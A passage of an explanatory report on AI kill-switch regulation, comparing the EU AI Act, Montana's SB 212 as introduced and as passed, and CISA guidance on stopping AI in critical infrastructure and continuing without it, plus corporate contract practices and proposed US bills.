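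Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly covers stopping the AI and includes little about keeping the service running afterwards. Another article mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them. The Act's introductory text also describes safety components of infrastructure as things the infrastructure can function without, such as systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, the rule would cover those monitors but might not cover an AI that a power grid could not run without.

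Montana came close to requiring a fallback for infrastructure controlled by AI. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), a bill to protect people's right to own and use computers, included a section on infrastructure that AI controls "in whole or in part". It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, to test a plan for continuing without the AI, and to review that plan every year.

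Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The final version, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), only requires an operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework. A plan that satisfies federal requirements is enough. The operator can write the policy after putting the AI into service, when withdrawing the AI may already be harder.

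| | Way to stop the AI | Way to continue without it | Regular testing of that fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Advised | Advised | No fixed schedule |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required for high-risk systems | Optional | Not required |
| Montana bill as introduced | Required | Required | Required |
| Montana law as passed | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The original Montana text is the only one of the four that would have required operators to show they could manage without AI. The backup clause in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is weaker because it only calls for a government department to consider such a requirement.

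### How companies are preparing

Some companies are already asking AI suppliers for contract terms that work like a kill switch, rather than waiting for a law, according to the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She says that large companies do not always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature, and cannot simply shut down a system that runs on someone else's computers. She advises them to decide in advance when to slow an AI down and when to stop it, without crippling the technology they have paid for.

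Such a contract lets a customer control its own use of a model, but it does not help much if the government shuts the model down for everybody. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need a plan for it. Members of Congress had by then introduced two more bills, both in September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act. There seem to be no published figures on how many hospitals or utilities have such a plan or have tried it.

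Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. This is easy if the model is writing a report, but stopping one halfway through rerouting power around a damaged line could leave the grid in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Its operator would need to divide the work into steps that are safe to stop between.

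The comparison with insiders also suggests a reason to remove a model that appears to be working well. American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave. While they are away, someone else does their work, which can expose fraud and shows whether the bank can manage without them.
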